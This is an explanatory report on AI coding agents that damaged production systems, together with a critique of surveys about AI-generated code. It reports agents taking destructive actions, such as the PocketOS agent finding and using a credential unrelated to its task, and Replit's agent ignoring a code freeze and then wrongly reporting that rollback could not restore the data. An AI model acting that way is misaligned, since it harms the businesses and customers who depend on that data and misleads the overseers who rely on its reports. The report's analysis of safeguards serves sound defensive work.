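A better model could take over some of these jobs, such as spotting an illegal contract, but people would still have to do others however capable the agent became. Andon Labs employs Andon Market's workers itself, on guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. The owner of Running Unattended had to open the accounts because an AI legally can't. Even an online shop, which needs nobody to stack shelves, needs a person or company to hold the payment account and take responsibility for refunds that never arrive.

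### What single trials can show

A single trial, like a company's account of its own agents, can show that something is possible but not how often it works. Luna hired staff and opened a shop, and agenthustler's agent earned $6.74 from strangers. Trials are also useful for exposing failures that a test designer might not think of, such as an agent holding an election by mistake.

Andon Labs' two 2026 businesses have both failed to make a profit, but two failures in a random sample of two would still be compatible with a success rate as high as 78% at 95% confidence. These two also aren't a random sample, because stories about exploding eggs and ten-million-dollar run rates get publicity, while an agent that makes $200 a month from a website probably doesn't.

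In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to its agents. One aim is to run many more experiments than the company could alone. Those experiments could show how often agents succeed if the company publishes every result, including those from businesses that close within a month.

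## Failures in production and surveys of engineers

An agent with access to a company's live database can lose far more than the agents in the public business trials, which risked only small budgets. Several agents have deleted such a database during routine development work.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin spent nine days building a web app with Replit's coding agent. According to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he told the agent to "freeze" the code and later found that it had erased the app's database of business contacts. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

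The freeze was only an instruction. The agent was working on the development version of the app but could also change production data, so the records were safe only if it followed that instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible".

The agent then reported that a rollback could not restore the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. If he had believed the report, he might have given up on recoverable data.

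Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, improve its rollback system and add a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. Fifteen months later the company launched Monitoring Agent, which can publish to production if the owner allows it.

### Kiro and the AWS outage

The Financial Times reported that in mid-December 2025 AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours, according to The Standard's summary of the report.

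Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a role with misconfigured access, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The fault affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon didn't explain in its statement how engineers noticed the fault or restored the service. The company has since required a second engineer's review for production access.

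The two accounts differ mainly over what to call the incident. Amazon described the involvement of AI tools as "a coincidence", according to The Decoder, and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. But it has published no comparison, and the role's excessive access explains how Kiro could delete the environment but doesn't explain why it did. An engineer with the same access might have done the same, though deleting a live system is an unusual way to change it. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, an AWS spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, so somebody had probably either changed that setting or approved the action.

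In March 2026 Amazon held a meeting about several outages of its online shop. Fortune (2026) reported that the Financial Times had seen two versions of a document for the meeting, and that the earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. Amazon replied that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In the outage that involved the tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The tool changed nothing itself, but having a person between it and production did not prevent the outage, because the engineer trusted its advice.

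### Two deletions in 2026

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, was using Claude Code to update a website when he realised it was destroying the live one. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, traces the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to remove. It erased the network, the services and a database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote afterwards that he had removed his own safety checks by letting the agent both plan the changes and carry them out.

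The second case hurt more people. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what followed:

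1. The agent searched for a token (a password that programs use) and found one in a file unrelated to its job.
2. Crane had created that token for managing web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider.
3. The agent sent Railway a single request, which deleted the production database along with the backups stored in the same volume. This took nine seconds.

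Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. The next morning, drivers came to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their schedules from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data by April 27, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab accepts part of the blame. When a customer deleted a volume on Railway's website, the deletion was delayed by 48 hours and could be cancelled, but when a program sent the same request, the deletion was immediate. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both and delays the deletion of backups. Crane complained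 that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one project did exist, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear.

### Agent error, excessive access and poor recovery

These mistakes became serious only because the agent made a bad decision, its access let that decision reach production, and the owner had no quick and certain way to undo the damage.

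| Case | Agent's error | Excessive access | Weakness in recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Deleted records during a freeze | Could change live data from development | The agent wrongly reported that rollback would fail |
| Kiro | Reportedly chose to delete a live environment | Role broader than intended, with no second reviewer | Reportedly took 13 hours |
| Grigorev | Treated the live system as a duplicate | Could delete it without asking | Needed the hosting company's help |
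| PocketOS | Guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | A token for domains could delete databases | Backups stored with the original, and no delay on deletion |

A more capable model might have avoided the errors in the second column, but narrower access would have made most of them harmless regardless of the model. PocketOS had told its agent not to run destructive commands unless asked. Crane similarly concludes that such instructions are only advice, and that the systems around the agent have to enforce the rules.

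The PocketOS case was partly an access problem, but the agent shares the blame with whoever left the credential within its reach. When it lacked a credential for what it was trying to do, it looked for someone else's and used it.

Missing backups can make such an error permanent. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that the backups restored only part of the data.

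### What limits the damage

Separating test data from live data is the most basic protection. An agent that can reach only a copy of the database can't delete the live data. The separation has to cover credentials too, since PocketOS had a staging environment and the agent still got out of it. Any agent that can read a machine's files can obtain a production token stored in them.

Limiting what a credential can do helps even when an agent finds one it wasn't meant to use. If Crane's token had worked only for domains, Railway would have rejected the request to delete the volume. Railway also offers a connection for agents that leaves no token on the machine and gives access only to the projects the user selects.

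Other limits apply when a new version goes live. paddo describes how several companies use them:

- **Gradual release.** Vercel can show a new version to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, for six hours at each stage.
- **Feature switches.** Feature flags, like those LaunchDarkly sells, let a developer deploy risky code switched off, but the switch has to exist before the trouble starts.
- **Automatic rollback.** Stripe, a payments company, deployed changes to its payments software 5,978 times in a year and automatically reversed 1,100 of them (18%) for failing a check. Some may have been false alarms.

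None of these three would have prevented the deletions, because they apply to releases. A shop can limit a faulty page to 5% of its customers, but deleting a shared database affects all of them. Delaying deletion works better, although Railway's 48 hours are barely enough for a small company. If an agent deletes an archive at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody checks over the weekend, the archive can no longer be restored on Monday morning.

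An agent that responds to incidents also needs a limit on how often it attempts a repair. The reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts that agents will repair many faults, but expects that their failed repairs will one day make a complicated incident worse. Engineers would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had done, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. None of the four cases above fits this forecast, since none began with a response to an outage. PocketOS comes closest, because the agent deleted the volume while attempting a repair.

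One way to reduce this risk is to let an agent investigate freely but restrict its changes. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses alerts for the team that runs Kiro's servers. Because 96.9% of the agent's actions only read data, requiring approval for the rest would interrupt engineers fairly rarely. Even a small share of changes can be dangerous, however, since a single request deleted PocketOS's database.

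### Changes that have no undo

A rollback restores the old program but doesn't undo what the new one did while running. The table draws partly on paddo's list of irreversible changes.

| Change | Why rollback doesn't reverse it | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | The old program has nothing to read | Backups stored elsewhere, and a practice restore |
| A removed database column | The old program still expects it | Add the new column first and keep both for a while |
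| Sent emails and messages | Customers already have them | A cap on recipients, and a trial on staff |
| Payments | A refund is a second payment, not an erasure | A spending limit, and a tested way to issue refunds |
| A mobile app update | Users have already installed it | Risky features switched off at first |

Even a good backup only partly undoes a deletion. Suppose the hypothetical online shop, with about 300 orders a day, makes a backup every midnight, and an agent deletes the database at 14:00. Restoring the backup recovers everything except the orders placed since midnight, roughly 175 of them. Those customers have already paid, so the owner has to match the payment company's records to orders that the shop no longer has. PocketOS faced the same task with a three-month gap in its data.

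Agents can also delete data with commands that seem harmless. Prisma, which makes database tools, warns that its "db push" command and others like it change a database to match the program's code and delete any data that no longer fits. Developers use such commands safely on test data, but an agent with access to production can mistake them for the normal way to apply an update. This is a reason to base approval requirements on what a command could destroy rather than its name.

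### New Relic's survey of 200 managers

In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report*, published in June 2026, 94% of respondents rated AI-generated code higher in quality than human-written code, and 78% reported an increase in production incidents.

Hanover Research conducted the survey online for New Relic, which sells monitoring software. The 200 respondents were American technology managers and executives at organisations that use AI to write software, and nearly all helped decide what software their organisation buys. They were therefore potential customers for New Relic, and often did not read the code or answer alerts at night themselves.

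The 94% is made up of the 61% of respondents who rated AI code "somewhat higher" and the 33% who rated it "much higher". New Relic describes this as a judgement made when code is reviewed, before it runs. Yet 62% of respondents said their teams often or always trust AI code enough to release it without checking it line by line. Some of the high ratings may therefore reflect how tidy the code looks at a glance.

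The survey behind the 78% figure measured whether the number of production incidents had gone up over the past 12 months, whatever their cause. paddo, for example, misreads it as a rise in incidents traceable to AI code. New Relic also reports that organisations were deploying more often, which could explain much of the rise. If a company deploys 100 times a month and 2% of deployments cause an incident, it has two incidents a month. If it doubles its deployments and the rate stays at 2%, it has four, and its manager would correctly report an increase even though the code is no worse.

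New Relic reports that 82% of organisations had at least one "production failure" tied specifically to AI code in six months. The chart behind this figure labels them "production challenges", and compliance or governance issues, at 30%, were among the four most common. The figure might therefore include problems that no customer would notice, such as an auditor's complaint about missing paperwork.

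The sample size is a smaller problem. With 200 randomly chosen respondents, the 78% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The survey is decent evidence that many managers see more incidents than a year ago and think AI code looks good, but it can't show whether the two are related.

### Undo's survey of 300 engineering leaders

Undo, which sells debugging tools, got a similar figure by asking a more direct question. In July and August 2026 it surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complicated, critical software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

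The survey result doesn't show how risky a single AI-assisted change is, because a large company may make so many changes that at least one incident is likely even if each change carries little risk. If a company makes 1,000 AI-assisted changes in six months and each has a 1 in 600 chance of causing an incident, it has about an 81% chance of at least one incident. A company that makes only 100 changes would have the same 81% chance if about 1 in 60 changes caused an incident.

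About 93% of the leaders surveyed said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong root-cause diagnosis. This is consistent with the tests on injected faults, in which agents often settled on a plausible but mistaken explanation. But the survey again counts companies, so it does not show how often diagnoses are wrong. The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineers fully understand it. Few companies can measure understanding, so this estimate is best treated as an impression.

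Respondents estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. Without the same figures from before the companies adopted AI, it isn't clear how much AI added to debugging time. Faster coding would reduce the hours spent producing code even if debugging took as long as before.

### The "1.7 times" and "43%" claims

People often cite two other figures about AI code as established facts. The first comes from CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review. Nolan reports that in December 2025 the company analysed 470 pull requests from open-source projects on GitHub and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code.

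The claim has become stronger as others have repeated it:

| Source | What AI code is said to have more of |
|---|---|
| CodeRabbit, as Nolan reports it | "Issues" |
| Clark and colleagues | "Defects" |
| New Relic | "Critical runtime issues" |

Reviewers find issues in pull requests before the code reaches production. These issues range from serious bugs to confusing names and repeated lines, and they may never cause a failure in production. A study of pull requests therefore can't support New Relic's version, which is about code that is already running.

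The ratio may also depend partly on the size of the pull requests. If CodeRabbit compared whole pull requests, and the AI-written ones were 50% longer, the difference per line would be only about 13% (1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.13). Developers also choose when to use AI, and may use it more for unfamiliar or tedious work. A fairer comparison would assign similar tasks at random to people with and without AI, and count the faults that reached users. CodeRabbit's figure is reasonable evidence that AI-written pull requests in open-source projects needed more correction in 2025, but models have improved a lot since then.

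The second claim, that 43% of code changes made by AI escape testing and cause production issues, is weaker. Clark and colleagues cite the figure from another source as background in their introduction to SREGym. Their own experiments don't test it, so SREGym's careful methods don't support it.

The figure is hard to believe if taken literally, because a team that merges 50 AI-written changes a week would then cause more than 20 production problems a week. Stripe's automatic checks rejected only 18% of deployments, even though they catch faults before most customers see them and some of the rejections may be false alarms. The figure is more plausible if an "issue" includes any time an engineer had to look into how new code was behaving, but then it isn't a failure rate. To measure a failure rate, a company would have to trace each incident to the change that caused it and count the changes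 that caused none.

### Why incident reports can't give a failure rate

Public reports can't be used to calculate how often AI agents fail, because they cover only some of the failures and don't give the number of attempts. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. That total would be alarming if agents had done 10,000 jobs but reassuring if they had done a billion. The number of jobs is unknown but certainly large, since Vercel alone handles about six million deployments a day and agents start more than half of them.

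The count of failures is also selective. Lemkin and Crane described their losses publicly, but a company that quietly restores a backup has little reason to mention it. Strange details also attract attention, and much of the coverage featured the dramatic confessions both agents wrote when asked to explain themselves. These confessions are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model can write a convincing but inaccurate explanation. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether rollback worked.

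Incident databases can preserve such errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his records. Its *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code, but Amazon says no AI-generated code was involved. AI wrote the summaries in both entries, and the OECD warns that they don't represent its official views. A count of these entries would measure news coverage as much as failures.

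Even a complete list of agent failures would need to be compared with failures caused by people and ordinary software. In October 2025, two copies of an AWS program that manages internet addresses interfered with each other, and one deleted a record that had just gone live. According to paddo, this took down a major database service for nearly three hours and disrupted other services for about 14. The program was conventional automation, but its error resembles those of the agents.

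Outages can happen close together without sharing a cause, so their timing alone is not evidence that AI caused them. Amazon described the outages it reviewed at its March meeting as separate and unrelated, although they all occurred within a week. Officials likewise found no evidence linking the technology outages of November 2026 to one another.
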